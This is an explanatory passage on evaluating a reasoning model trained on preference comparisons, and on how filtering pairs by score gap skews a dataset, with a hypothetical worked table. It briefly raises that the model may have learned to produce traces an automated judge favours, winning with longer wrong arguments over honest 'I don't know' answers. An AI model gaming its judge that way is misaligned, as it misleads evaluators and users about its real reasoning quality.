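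The same judge later compared traces from the 14-billion-parameter model with traces from one that had skipped the comparison training, to test whether that training had improved the model's reasoning. In each pair, both answers were right or both were wrong. After a correction for the judge's position bias, the model with the comparison training won 55.9% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. It won 49.9% when both answers were right and 64.6% when both were wrong.

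An automated judge made these comparisons, so the result may partly show that the model had learned to produce the kind of trace this judge picks. Some of the wins also seem debatable. When both answers were wrong and the specially trained model's trace was much longer, it usually won because the other model had given up with "I don't know" or forced a one-line answer. A reader might well prefer an honest "I don't know" to a longer wrong argument. The paper also reports stable verdicts for 434 pairs but lists results for only 341.

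### What filtering by score gap removes

Keeping only pairs with large score gaps should reduce conflicts between a metric's labels and people's choices, but it can also change which qualities the dataset covers. Suppose that in a hypothetical dataset, people's choices depend on correctness in 6,000 pairs and on clarity in 4,000, and the metric scores correctness but not clarity. Its labels for the clarity pairs are no better than guesses. A developer who keeps only the 4,000 pairs with the largest gaps could discard most of the clarity pairs.

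| What people's choice depends on | Pairs before filtering | Conflicting labels | Pairs kept | Conflicting labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 6,000 | 1,400 (23%) | 3,600 | 360 (10%) |
| Clarity | 4,000 | 2,000 (50%) | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| All pairs | 10,000 | 3,400 (34%) | 4,000 | 560 (14%) |

The share of conflicting labels falls from 34% to 14%, but the share of pairs in which people care about clarity also falls, from 40% to 10%. Most of the clarity pairs disappear because their two rationales are about equally correct and so have close scores.

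The model loses little by not training on those pairs, since their labels were guesses. But the remaining pairs don't train it to write more clearly, however many of them the developer adds. Filtering also makes the metric look better than it is. The metric agrees with people on 86% of the remaining pairs, but on only 66% of the original ones. To train the model to write clearly, the developer would need people to label some of the pairs with small gaps.

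Keeping only pairs with large score gaps can even make conflicts between the metric and readers' preferences more common. If the metric penalises redundancy and the readers are beginners who want every step explained, a one-line solution would score far above a fully explained one, even though beginners would prefer the full explanation. Filtering by gap would keep these pairs. Before choosing a cut-off, a developer can check for this by having people label a few hundred pairs and measuring how often their choices match the metric's ranking for small, medium and large gaps.
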